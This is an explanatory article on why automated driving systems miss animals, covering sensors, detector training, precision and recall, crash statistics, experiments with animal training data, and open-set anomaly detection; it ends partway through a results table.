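# Why automated driving systems miss animals: detection failures and the gaps in how they are measured

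## How a driving system detects objects, and what it means to miss an animal

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle for some or all of a trip. Its perception stack turns raw sensor signals into a list of objects on the road, with their positions and speeds. Developers built these stacks mainly to detect vehicles and people, and they handle animals poorly. Cars running such software have driven into deer and run over pets. Silva and Calabrese observe in *Emerging opportunities for wildlife with sustainable autonomous transportation* that research on automated vehicles deals almost exclusively with city streets and pedestrians, and that little of it transfers to wildlife.

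### From sensor signal to brake

Suppose a deer is standing in the lane of a country road at dusk, and a car is approaching at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second.

A driving system can detect a deer only if its sensors register it. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, which draws on interviews with two academics, describes what each sensor does. Cameras record colour and shape, but they can misjudge an object's distance and they perform poorly in bad weather. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed well, but its resolution is too low to distinguish an old tyre from a living animal. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and it uses millions of pulses to build a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Developers can also use thermal cameras, which image the heat that objects emit in the far infrared. Most developers combine several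 sensors to compensate for the weaknesses of each, but Tesla's driving software uses only cameras.

The signals then go to an object detector, a model that marks objects in sensor data with a box, a class and a confidence score. The class comes from a fixed class list, such as car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Developers train the detector on recordings in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. Anything unlabeled in those recordings is treated as background, and the detector learns not to report it. If the list includes animals, the output for the deer might be a box, the class "animal" and a score of 0.62. Otherwise, the deer is an out-of-label object, and the detector can only give it some other class or leave it out. Some stacks also use class-agnostic detection, which reports an object without classifying it. A clump of lidar points rising from the road surface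 can be enough for such a detection.

Detectors produce many low-scoring boxes, often around shadows and bushes, so software discards every detection below a confidence threshold. The deer's box passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.7. A very low threshold would keep the deer, but the car would also react to things that are harmless or absent. A car that stopped or swerved for every small branch or snowbank would not get far, as Popular Science points out. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, gave the magazine the example of a foam cooler falling off a truck on a busy highway, where a car that brakes hard for it may cause a pile-up.

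The tracker is software that links detections over time to estimate an object's speed and path, which a single box in one camera frame can't provide. Detectors often drop objects for a frame or two, and trackers can tolerate these short gaps but not long ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Those numbers are specific to that scenario, but a deer in the lane poses the same kind of problem.

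The software uses the track to predict where the deer will be over the next few seconds and compares that with the car's own path. If the two meet, the planner, the component that chooses speed and steering, should brake. A car braking hard on dry asphalt, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 45 metres to stop from 90 km/h. If braking starts 30 metres from the deer, the car still hits it at about 52 km/h. At 90 km/h, the car travels another 12.5 metres for every half second that braking is delayed.

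### Recall, precision and average precision

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. A common rule counts a detection as correct if the class is right and the overlap of the two boxes is at least half of the total area they cover.

Suppose a set of images contains five deer, and the detector returns six boxes labeled "deer". The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest score. The fifth deer gets no box.

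| Score | What is in the box | Precision down to this row | Recall down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | deer | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.90 | deer | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.70 | bush | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.55 | deer | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.30 | mailbox | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.20 | deer | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports four boxes, three around deer and one around a bush. It has found three of the five deer, so recall is 60% and precision is 75%. The two unreported deer are missed detections, or false negatives. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the box around the bush and one around a deer, so precision rises to 100% but recall falls to 40%.

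Average precision combines the results at all possible thresholds into one number for one class. In its simplest form, it takes the precision at each row where a new deer is detected, enters zero for any deer that is never detected, and averages over all five: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5, or about 0.68. Benchmarks then usually average this number over every class. A detector without an animal class has no average precision for animals. The 0.68 also includes credit for the deer with a score of 0.20, even though a car with a threshold of 0.5 would not react to it.

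Recall per image also differs from the chance of hitting an animal, because misses in consecutive frames are far from independent. A deer that blends into the road in one frame blends into it in the next, so misses come in long runs, which an average over images doesn't show. If frames were independent, a detector with 60% recall would have a 0.4 to the ninth power chance of missing the deer nine times in a row, roughly 1 in 3,800, and a tracker would bridge nearly every gap between detections.

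### Five ways to miss an animal

People say that a car missed an animal when it fails to slow down for one. At least five different events fit that description.

The sensors may record little or no signal from an animal, such as a deer behind roadside brush or, if the car has only cameras, a dark dog beyond the reach of the headlights. No software can recover the missing information.

A detector can miss an animal that is in the image, either by drawing no box around it or by drawing one with a score below the threshold. Mitra suggested to Popular Science that something like this happened when a Tesla drove through a deer at speed. The deer was small and grey, against grey pavement and in line with the road markings, so the image probably had few features to pick up. He and William Riggs of the University of San Francisco added that the network may have had too little training on deer from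 that angle. Both were judging from outside, and the first explanation concerns the signal while the second concerns the training.

The detector may report the animal under the wrong class, such as labeling a calf as a pedestrian. This counts as an error on a benchmark but may cause no problem on the road, because a planner can brake for any object in the lane, whatever its class. The class matters more when the system predicts how the animal will move. Software that mistakes a deer for a pedestrian will predict that it moves at a walking pace and does not leap.

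A system can detect an animal correctly but misjudge its distance or path. It might place a deer 60 metres away when it is actually 40, or predict that the deer will stay on the verge when it is about to jump into the road.

Finally, the system may get the animal's class, distance and path right but still respond late or not at all. The planner may not respond because a vehicle is close behind, or the processing may take too long. Silva and Calabrese cite an early animal-detection system that took 2.04 to 3.24 seconds to respond, so it could alert a driver in time only at speeds below 35 km/h.

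These five failures look alike on a dashcam. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) draws on 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions about animals and automated vehicles, drones and robots, and lists failures to detect, alongside collisions, among the physical risks to animals. Video of an encounter can show that a car did not slow down, but it seldom shows which step went wrong. To tell the five failures apart, an investigator needs the sensor recordings and the software's logs, which companies hold.

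### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The consequences of a miss also depend on whether a human or the system is in charge of the car. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the system assists a human, who must drive or at least watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the system drives under some conditions, and the human must take over on request. At level 4, nobody needs to take over, but the system operates only within set limits, such as a certain area or fair weather. Level 5 would remove those limits.

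Automatic emergency braking, now common in ordinary cars, is at the bottom of this scale. It brakes when it predicts a collision and otherwise leaves the driving to the human. Engineers have reason to make it intervene late and only on strong evidence, because a human is already driving and a needless emergency stop is itself dangerous. Tesla's Full Self-Driving does far more of the driving, but according to Popular Science, it still requires hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Riggs called the gap between Tesla's system and Waymo's "night and day". Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, belongs to the higher levels, as does Amazon's Zoox.

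According to Silva and Calabrese, a system at any level of automation has to find an animal in or near the lane, track and predict its motion, and assess the risk of a collision. An assistance system can then warn the driver, whereas a driverless one must choose a response by itself. So when a supervised car hits a deer, both the system and the driver have failed to brake in time. A robotaxi has no driver to brake if the system fails, but it often carries more sensors.

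### How often cars hit animals

Nearly all collisions with animals still involve human drivers, and the size of the problem depends heavily on what one counts. According to the newest US figures, in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), 210 people died in 2024 in crashes that began with a vehicle striking an animal, about half a percent of all US road deaths that year. There were 234 such deaths in 2023 and 89 in 1975. In many of these crashes, the worst harm came after the vehicle struck the animal, when it rolled over or hit a tree or another vehicle. The count excludes crashes in which a driver swerves, misses the deer and hits a tree.

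In 2023, police reported 337,647 crashes that began with a vehicle hitting a live animal, or 5.5% of all reported crashes, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Of these animal crashes, 218 were fatal and 40,950 caused injuries. The other 296,478, nearly nine in ten, damaged only property.

Insurance claims are several times higher. State Farm's *How likely are you to have an animal collision?* estimates over 1.6 million US claims between July 2025 and June 2026, or odds of 1 in 145 for a driver. For the previous twelve months, State Farm (2025) estimated 1.7 million, more than 1.1 million of them for deer. The ten most frequent entries also include rodents, dogs, raccoons, cattle and "unknown". These are one insurer's estimates for the whole country. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) reports a rate of 13 animal-strike claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years in November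 2023. Claims peak in November, during deer mating season, whereas deaths in 2024 peaked between July and September.

Police figures undercount wildlife collisions because many are never reported to the police. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which road crews recovered five to ten carcasses for every collision the police recorded. The shortfall varies from place to place. Montana's transportation department counted 60,858 carcasses over a decade in which the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions, a ratio of about 2.6. A change in reporting rules alone can also change the count. After North Dakota in 2013 limited its reporting requirement to crashes with injuries or deaths, reported wildlife collisions fell from 3,488 a year to 133.

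None of these figures is a good measure of the harm to animals. Silva and Calabrese cite a prediction that more than 194 million birds and 29 million mammals are killed on Europe's roads each year. Most of those collisions probably don't dent the car, let alone lead to an insurance claim, and a driving system that braked reliably for every deer and cow would not prevent most of the deaths.

### Four explanations

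Engineers and researchers give four explanations for why automated driving systems miss animals. The first is that training recordings contain few or no labelled animals, so detectors treat animals as background. The second is that any fixed list of object types leaves out some animals, however many recordings are added, so a car needs a way to react to obstacles it cannot classify. The third is that sensors receive too little light, heat or laser reflection from a small, dark or distant animal for a detector to work with. The fourth is that the detector finds the animal, but later software misjudges its distance, motion or importance, and the car brakes late or keeps its speed.

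## The view that detectors miss animals because they were never trained on them

Driving datasets mainly show city streets, where people and vehicles far outnumber animals. nuScenes, a large public dataset, labels animals but contains very few of them. A detector whose training labels cover people and vehicles but few or no animals has therefore had almost no training in detecting a dog or a deer. Training also penalises the detector for reporting an animal that nobody labeled.

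### What training does to an unlabeled dog

A detector is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each image, it examines thousands of candidate regions and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for every class on its list. The training software compares these scores with the labeled boxes that people drew around objects. A region that overlaps a box closely enough should score high for that box's class, while a region that overlaps no box counts as background and should score zero for every class. The software then computes a loss, a number that grows with the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

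Consider a street scene in which annotators drew boxes around every person and car but ignored a dog on the pavement. The dog's region is background, so its loss is

loss = −[log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂) + … + log(1 − pₙ)]

where each p is the score for one of the n classes and the logarithm is natural. Suppose that a half-trained detector scores the region 0.4 as a person, since it contains a head and legs, and close to zero as anything else. The person term costs −log(0.6), or 0.51, and the other terms add almost nothing. A score of 0.1 would cost 0.11, and a score of 0.9 would cost 2.30. The loss reaches zero only if the detector gives the dog no score at all.

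A network computes a score p from a raw output z, which can be any number, using p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of the loss with respect to z is p itself, so training pushes z down hardest for the animals that the detector scores highest. Lowering z by 2 drops the dog's score from 0.4 to 0.08, below any threshold that a car could use. The same weights also score every other region, so the update lowers the scores of other dogs, and probably those of other animals with similar legs and flanks.

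Many detectors compute the loss on only a sample of the background, and some choose the regions with the highest loss. This reduces the training spent on empty road and sky, but concentrates it on background that looks like an object, including unlabeled animals. In two-stage detectors, the first stage selects regions that probably contain some object, and its training also treats unlabeled regions as empty. If the first stage rejects a dog, the second stage can't classify it.

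Researchers in general object detection know this problem well. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) attributes detectors' suppression of unfamiliar objects to the false assumption that unlabeled regions contain no objects. *Improved Region Proposal Network for Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection* (2023) gives the example of an unlabeled cow in a training image. The detector learns to treat that cow as background, which conflicts with the training signal if developers later add a few labeled cows.

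*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) measured how missing labels affect a detector during training. The researchers removed 10% of the labels at random, across all classes, and recorded how often the detector found the affected objects before and after it trained on their images. Detection fell right after each such step, then recovered. It rose overall during the first five passes through the data, although the detector learned these objects more slowly than the labeled ones. The recovery came from training on other, labeled objects of the same class. A dataset without dog labels provides no such help for dogs, so the detector would probably suppress them more completely, but the experiment did not test this directly because it did not remove a whole class.

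*Large-Scale Object Discovery and Detector Adaptation from Unlabeled Video* (2017) reports a less alarming result. The researchers trained a detector on objects extracted automatically from driving video, and its scores hardly differed whether regions with unidentified objects were counted as background or not. However, the scores measured detection of known categories such as cars and pedestrians. Treating dogs as background may well ruin a detector's ability to find them while doing little harm to its detection of cars.

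The mechanism also works only if animals appear in the training images. City recordings contain plenty of dogs on leads but hardly any moose. Training lowers the scores for dogs but gives no signal about moose, so a moose's score depends on the features it shares with people, cars and background. Developers could label the dogs in their existing recordings, but they would need new images for moose.

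They can also remove the penalty without labeling anything by hand. *Label, Verify, Correct* (2021) describes "ignore regions", which software places over possible unlabeled objects. If a candidate box overlaps an ignore region by more than half, the detector's first stage treats it as an object, and the second stage trains on it neither as an object nor as background. With this method, the detector would no longer be penalized for reporting a dog, but it would still have no class to report it under.

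### Learned shape

A detector also learns from labels which outlines to look for. Many detectors start from standard boxes of several sizes and proportions at each point of the image, then adjust the ones that seem to contain something. The proportions often include boxes twice as tall as wide and boxes twice as wide as tall, so in principle some box fits almost any animal. When a detector is trained on pedestrians, though, nearly all the examples of people are matched to the tall boxes and nearly all the examples of cars to the wide ones. A deer seen from the side has a horizontal body on four thin legs and fits a roughly square box. A dog at the same distance may be a third as tall as an adult. The detector has never been trained to find either. Many lidar detectors are tied even more closely to size, since they start from boxes with the typical real-world dimensions of each class, such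 as 1.7 metres tall and less than a metre long for a pedestrian.

Suppose a detector responds to a deer anyway and places a person-shaped box over its head and forelegs. If the deer fills a box 1.6 metres long and 1.4 metres high, and the detector's box is the same height but only 0.6 metres wide, the two overlap by 37.5%. Under the usual rule, which requires 50% overlap, a benchmark counts both a missed deer and a false detection, even though a car might have braked for the box.

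Animals also change their outline more than people do when they turn. A person is tall and narrow from every side, but a deer looks narrow when it faces the car and wide when it crosses the road. In *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta, Chand and Kavati (2020) criticise an earlier moose detector because it recognised moose only from the side and could not detect those standing in the lane facing the car.

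It's hard to say how many misses come from shape alone. When developers add labeled animals to the training data, they both remove the background penalty and teach the detector the new outlines, so they can't tell which change caused an improvement.

### From pedestrians to wildlife

Silva and Calabrese argue more broadly that research centred on pedestrians transfers poorly to wildlife. Species differ greatly in body shape, and also in how they move, sense a vehicle and respond to it. Software for pedestrians can use a person's posture or signals to judge whether they are about to cross. Animals give different cues, so the same software may wrongly predict what they will do next.

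Ecologists have their own animal detectors, but Silva and Calabrese consider these a poor fit for cars too. Most of them sort pictures that have already been collected, for example by camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by nearby movement. Many need some manual work, an uncluttered background or an animal that faces the camera. A car has to detect an animal immediately, from any side, while both are moving.

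That gap in the data remains. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a detector for British wildlife. Its dataset contains 48,165 labeled animals, mostly from camera traps, including nearly 5,000 roe, red or fallow deer and 1,353 cattle. The class list includes cars, but the dataset has no labeled cars yet. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) reports a mean average precision, the average over all classes, of 92% and 90% on two animal datasets with a detector of only 5.5 megabytes. Modern networks can clearly learn to find animals, and small ones can do it with few computing resources. These scores are for wildlife monitoring, though, and a camera fixed to a tree has the same background in every picture, unlike a camera on a moving car.

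Silva and Calabrese reviewed the few animal detectors that existed for vehicles, most of which were trained on a single species. An early system reached 82.5% accuracy but was slow. A thermal system reached 89% but took one to three seconds to process an image. Another used faster networks but did not track the animals. They list the detector by Gupta and colleagues at 81% accuracy, but that figure is the average precision for dogs, so it isn't comparable with the others. They also object that this detector needs clear lane markings.

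They therefore recommend that developers begin with common species that are likely to damage a car or hurt its occupants, and add finer distinctions between species later. Automated cars could supply the missing data by recording their encounters with animals, if owners agree. In a more cautious version of the paper, they warn that reducing wildlife collisions may be beyond current technology.

### What happens when developers add animals

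If missing labels cause the misses, then training on animals should prevent them. Several groups tried this between 2018 and 2024.

Silva and Calabrese mention a kangaroo detector as an example of how synthetic data might fill the gap. Its Australian developers had almost no labelled images of kangaroos in traffic. They recorded the movements of kangaroos standing, walking and hopping, transferred these to a three-dimensional model, and placed the model in four simulated road scenes. From these scenes they produced 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel records distance instead of colour. They trained a two-stage detector on 12,000 images and tested it on 5,000 from different scenes, where it reached an average precision of 92%.

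They then tested it on more than 250 real depth images of kangaroos, taken at night in urban traffic settings. The detector had never trained on a real kangaroo, but its average precision was 86%. A smaller network with the same training scored 55%, and an older method based on hand-designed outline features scored 20%. Depth images probably made it easier to go from simulation to reality, because they leave out fur, colour and light. But the real images came from a Kinect, a games-console sensor that measures depth reliably over only a few metres. A car at 90 km/h covers that distance in a fraction of a second, so the result doesn't establish that the method works at braking distance.

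The largest of these experiments had much less encouraging results. In *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments*, Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues (2019) wanted to detect large animals from a patrol vehicle at Edmonton's airport and from buses on Alberta's highways. They collected 163,610 labeled images of bears, bison, cows, coyotes, deer, elk, horses and moose. Most were frames from 572 video clips, which they filmed at places such as the Calgary Zoo or took from YouTube and a stock-footage company. They then took eight detectors already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and trained them further on the animal images.

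In the hardest test, eight detectors trained on about 1,000 frames per species from some of the clips and were tested on different clips. They were scored at the threshold where average recall equals average precision. All eight scored between 35% and 60%, so at that setting even the best missed about two animals in five. When the same number of training frames was spread across all the clips, so that the detectors had trained on nearly every background in the test, the scores were almost perfect. In another run, with six species and 67 clips of each, a single training frame per clip was enough for a score of about 90%.

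Both tests used the same species and the same amount of data, and only the backgrounds differed. Most of the detectors tended to miss the animal when the background was new. YOLOv3, a fast single-stage detector, more often reported the wrong species. After training on bears in one kind of scene, it would call a deer in a similar scene a bear. Such confusions are fairly harmless for braking, and YOLOv3's score more than doubled when Singh and colleagues stopped penalising them.

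They also tried to recover the missed animals without new data. Tracking could help only if the detector found an animal in one frame and then lost it for several, which seldom happened. The tracker improved recall very little and prolonged false detections. Combining three detectors' outputs did even worse. When a detector failed on a scene, it usually failed for the whole scene, which is consistent with misses coming in long runs.

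Their solution was to cut animals out of existing pictures and paste them into photographs of airports and highways. Detectors trained on only 78 of these images per species beat versions trained on 1,000 real photographs or 20,000 video frames per species. But the test favored the detectors trained on synthetic images, because every test image was also synthetic and had a background they had already trained on. Singh and colleagues used 26 backgrounds, trained on three animal poses from each (hence 78 images), and tested on the remaining poses. The result supports preparing a detector this way for a known airport fence or bus route, but offers little assurance for roads that weren't photographed for training.

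Gupta and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector already trained on COCO, without training it further on animals. COCO's classes include cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. In YouTube dashcam videos filmed in India, the United States, Australia and elsewhere, the detector found 83% of the cows and 86% of the dogs, with a precision of 87% for cows and 84% for dogs.

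These figures are good evidence that labels matter. Nobody had trained the detector specifically for roads, but it still found most of the cows and dogs there. COCO has thousands of labeled examples for most of its classes, in very varied surroundings, which may explain why training on it transferred better than training on frames from a few hundred video clips. But the sample was small, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and it may favor easy cases because people tend to upload dashcam clips in which the animal is easy to see.

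The most realistic trial took place beside a road in Queensland, where traffic kills cassowaries, large flightless birds that are threatened in Australia. Li, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Endangered Alert*, set up roadside cameras that switched on a warning sign when a bird approached. Each week, the site recorded over 60,000 vehicles and an average of 17 cassowaries. The researchers trained the first detector only on synthetic images, which they made by pasting cassowaries from web photographs into pictures of the site. The detector then sent likely detections to a larger model on a remote server, which links images with text and labeled them automatically. The researchers used these labeled images to train the next version.

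They compared ten versions on the same field images, using a threshold that produced false detections in fewer than 0.4% of the images without a cassowary. When the bird was within 100 metres, the first version detected it in 4.2% of images on average, and the last version, four months later, detected it in 78.5%. Between 100 and 200 metres, the detection rate rose from 2.6% to 30%.

This experiment isolates the effect of training data better than any other here, because the site, the cameras and the type of network stayed the same. It supports the view that training data matters, but "never trained on them" is too simple a description of the problem, since a detector can be trained on the right class and still miss nearly every animal. The version that scored 4.2% had trained on labeled cassowaries, but not on real ones at that roadside, in that light and at those distances.

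An earlier version of the detector, which scored 73.7% within 100 metres, ran the warning sign over 62 days in May and June 2024. The whole system caught 194 cassowary visits and missed six, a recall of 97%. A bird usually stayed in view for many frames and could appear on several cameras, so the system could miss it in some images and still give a warning. The true recall may be a little lower, because the list of visits started from the detector's own reports, which people then checked against recordings.

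### Newer datasets

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds more animals to driving datasets. In *Region-Specific Road Object Detection in African Environments*, Muzata, Nkundineza and Kimotho (2026) argue that the standard datasets represent the orderly roads of North America, Europe and East Asia. They collected 3,236 images from online sources and from roads in Kenya and Zimbabwe, and labeled objects in 11 classes. One class covers wild animals (kudus and elephants), and another covers domestic animals such as cattle, goats, donkeys and dogs. The other classes include people, minibuses, motorcycles, potholes and unmarked speed bumps.

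They trained small versions of three recent YOLO detectors. The best of them, YOLOv8, had a recall of 72%, a precision of 82% and a mean average precision of 80%. They then added cropped, brightened, noisy and rain-streaked copies of the images, bringing the total to 15,548, and mean average precision rose to 94%. The copies contain no new animals or places, so part of this gain may reflect how closely the test images resemble the training images. The scores are also averages over all 11 classes, including minibuses and potholes, so they are a poor guide to how well the detectors find elephants.

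Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AniDriveQA*, instead present a dataset of questions and answers about driving scenes that contain animals, meant for models that combine images and language. They, too, see the rarity of animals as part of the difficulty, along with their unpredictability. Other groups continue to build animal detectors for thermal cameras, including one for deer in *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) and one that relies on synthetic images in *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026).

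### New places, new species and moving cameras

The table compares where each detector's training and test images came from. The scores use different measures and shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Detector | Training images | Test images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo detector | Simulated roads | Real urban surroundings at night, short-range depth sensor | 86% average precision |
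| Singh and colleagues, new scenes | Some video clips | Other clips | 35–60% recall and precision |
| Singh and colleagues, familiar scenes | One frame from each clip | Other frames from the same clips | About 90% recall and precision |
| Gupta and colleagues | Everyday photographs | Dashcam clips from several countries | 79–81% average precision |
| Li and colleagues, last version | Synthetic and field images | Same roadside site | 78.5% recall within 100 metres |
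| Muzata and colleagues | Online images and African roads | Held-back images from the same collection | 94% mean average precision |

Much of the detectors' success comes from familiar scenery. The cassowary detector worked at the site where it had collected its training data. Muzata and colleagues tested their detectors on a five-minute video from Thika Road in Nairobi, where they had taken some of their training photographs. Gupta and colleagues' results are the main exception among the colour-camera detectors, and suggest that a large and varied set of labels can make up for a lack of local images. Nobody has repeated that test with a large sample of road animals.

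These experiments provide little evidence about new species, because all of them tested detectors on species covered in training. Gupta and colleagues used footage from Australia and the United States, but their class list did not include kangaroos or deer, and they scored only cows and dogs. Finding out whether a detector trained on cows will also detect a moose requires transfer tests.

Detection is also harder from a moving car, because the background changes in every frame and the animal grows from a few pixels to its full size within seconds. Li and colleagues used stationary cameras. Singh and colleagues intended their detectors for vehicles, but scored them on collected clips and photographs, not on the airport patrol or the buses. Only the dashcam clips come close to the view from a car at speed, and they are also the least systematic of the tests.

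### The cost of false alarms

Adding animals to the class list creates a new source of false alarms. The cassowary system raised 59 in 62 days, triggered by vehicles, people, vegetation, other animals and shadows. They became a little more frequent in early June, when the weather differed from that in the training images. This is a good record for a warning sign, since lighting up about once a day for no reason does little harm to drivers.

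False detections are a bigger problem in a car than in a roadside system. The cassowary detector reported a bird in about 0.37% of the test images that contained none. At that rate, a car camera running at 30 frames per second would produce a false detection every nine seconds. The roadside system avoided this by combining evidence over many frames and several cameras. A car can do the same, but each extra frame it waits for adds to the stopping distance.

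The rarity of animals makes the problem worse. At the Queensland site, about three cassowary visits and one false alarm a day gave a precision of 77%. With a tenth as many cassowary visits and the same number of false alarms, the system's precision would drop to about 25%, meaning three out of four warnings would be false. Most stretches of road have a deer or a cow on them far less often than that site had cassowaries.

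Developers can raise the confidence threshold, but it is hard to choose one that works for all animals. Singh and colleagues found that the best threshold differed widely between species. For YOLOv3, the threshold that balanced recall and precision was often below 0.05 and sometimes below 0.01. A driving system that discarded every detection below 0.5 would lose many of the animals YOLOv3 had found.

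Adding more animal names can also create confusion. Li and colleagues improved their automatic labeling by searching for related terms, such as "flightless bird" as well as "cassowary". On a public set of photographs, this helped with 17 of 19 object types but lowered the scores for sheep and cows, because terms such as "llama" and "ibex" brought in false matches. Gupta and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.026% for their complete warning system, but they give it as a share of "patterns", which they don't define, so it can't be converted into false alarms per hour or per kilometre.

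A direct test would train the same detector twice on the same driving data, once with animal labels and once without, and then drive both versions long distances on ordinary roads. Comparing how many animals each version detected and how many needless stops it made would show the benefits and drawbacks of the labels. Singh et al., Gupta et al. and Li et al. each measured part of this, but none made that comparison.

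## The view that no list of animal classes can be complete

Labels help only with the animals that someone has labeled. COCO has zebras and giraffes but no deer, moose or kangaroos, and the wild animals in Muzata and colleagues' African dataset are kudus and elephants. Some researchers doubt that longer lists will ever close this gap. Because a car will eventually meet an animal that isn't on its list, they think its software must react to any solid object in its path, even one it can't classify.

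### Why longer lists may not be enough

Each kind of unusual object is rare, but there are many kinds. In *VOLA*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a mattress that fell off a truck, a loose tyre and a deer crossing a rural road, and argue that cars can't avoid such cases altogether. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare object and a car meets each kind once in 10 million kilometres, so that it meets one of them every 10,000 kilometres. If developers add 100 kinds to the class list, the car still meets an unlisted one about every 11,000 kilometres. In reality some kinds are far more common than others, so adding deer helps a lot. But each further species helps less, and pictures of it are harder to find. Li and colleagues spent four months at a single roadside improving the detection of one bird species.

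A closed list also fails without warning. If a detector draws no box around a wild boar, the planner receives an empty road and no signal to slow down. A report of an unknown object 40 metres ahead would at least provide that signal. The species often doesn't matter, since a car should brake for a cow, a camel or a wardrobe in its lane. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) calls the range of possible road hazards virtually unbounded and concludes that nobody can list them all before training.

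### Closed-set and open-set detection

A closed-set detector can report only the classes on its list. An open-set detector can also report that something belongs to none of them.

The difference is easiest to see in semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Many of these networks train on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes, and use 19 of its classes. For each pixel, the network computes a raw output z for every class and converts these outputs into probabilities:

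p(class c) = e^z(c) / [e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n)]

A closed-set network's class probabilities for each pixel always add up to 1, so it gives every pixel one of its classes, even a pixel on a wild boar. For example, a network might have only three classes: road, person and car. If its raw outputs for a pixel on the boar are 2, 1.5 and 1, the probabilities are about 51%, 31% and 19%, so it labels the pixel as road. An open-set version adds an anomaly score. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest probability, which is 0.49 here. With a threshold of 0.4, the software would mark the pixel as unknown.

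This fails if the raw outputs are 6, 1 and 0. The network then gives the pixel a 99% probability of being road, and the anomaly score is 0.01. According to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), networks tend to be overconfident in this way about objects absent from their training, so low confidence alone is a poor way to detect unknown objects.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish anomalies from obstacles. An anomaly is an object anywhere in the picture that fits none of the training classes. An obstacle is anything on the road that a car shouldn't drive into, whether or not its class is known. A camel in a field is an anomaly but not an obstacle, while a pedestrian in the lane is an obstacle from a known class. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction with a fallen tree, which blocks the road even though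 vegetation is a familiar class. Much of the research measures how well systems detect anomalies, although a car needs to detect obstacles.

### Learned objectness

An ordinary two-stage detector estimates whether a region contains an object of any kind, but training penalizes it for detecting unlabeled animals, so it learns to treat them as background. Methods based on learned objectness aim to remove that penalty. One design trains the network only on regions near labeled objects, to predict how well each candidate box fits. A box that covers a labeled car exactly should score 1, and a box that overlaps it by 60% should score 0.6. Training excludes regions far from any label, so the network doesn't learn to treat an unlabeled dog on the pavement as background. On the road, the detector reports every box with a high predicted fit, whatever is inside.

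Another approach is to search the training images for regions that look like objects but match no label, and to train the detector on them as a class called "unknown". An unlabeled dog then serves as an example of an object.

Both approaches assume that animals share general features with labeled objects, such as a closed outline and a texture that differs from the surroundings. This assumption is plausible for a cow on asphalt but less so for a deer half hidden in brush. Manhole covers, painted arrows and patches of shade also have some of these features.

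### Anomaly segmentation

Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels that don't seem to fit any class a model was trained on. Chan and colleagues compared several ways to score how anomalous each pixel is, nearly all of them built on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.

One group of methods measures uncertainty. Researchers can use the network's highest class probability. They can also run the network many times with random parts switched off, or run several networks, and measure how much the answers disagree. Other methods measure how far a pixel's internal features lie from those of the training data.

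In image resynthesis, a second network redraws the photograph using only the classes the first network predicted. If the first network labeled a deer as road, the second draws asphalt in its place, and a third network marks the difference between the two pictures.

A method called maximized entropy instead retrains the segmentation network with extra images of things outside its class list. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

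H = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ]

In the three-class example, the uncertain boar pixel has an entropy of 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10, while the overconfident one has 0.06. The training minimises

loss = (1 − λ) × (error on street scenes) + λ × (error on outlier images)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the probabilities on an outlier are all equal, so the network learns to give high entropy to anything that resembles the outliers.

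#### RoadAnomaly21

Chan and colleagues tested these methods on RoadAnomaly21, a set of 100 photographs from the web with 26 types of anomaly. Animals appear in 66 of the images, as the only anomalies in 59 and alongside unusual vehicles in seven. Of the remaining images, 23 show vehicles such as rickshaws and jet skis, and 11 show other things, such as tents and traffic cones.

The table gives results for the 59 images with only animals. Average precision here counts pixels instead of boxes. The last column gives the share of normal pixels that a method also marks when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the animal pixels.

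| Method | Uses outlier data in training | Average precision | Normal pixels marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | No | 25% | 76% |
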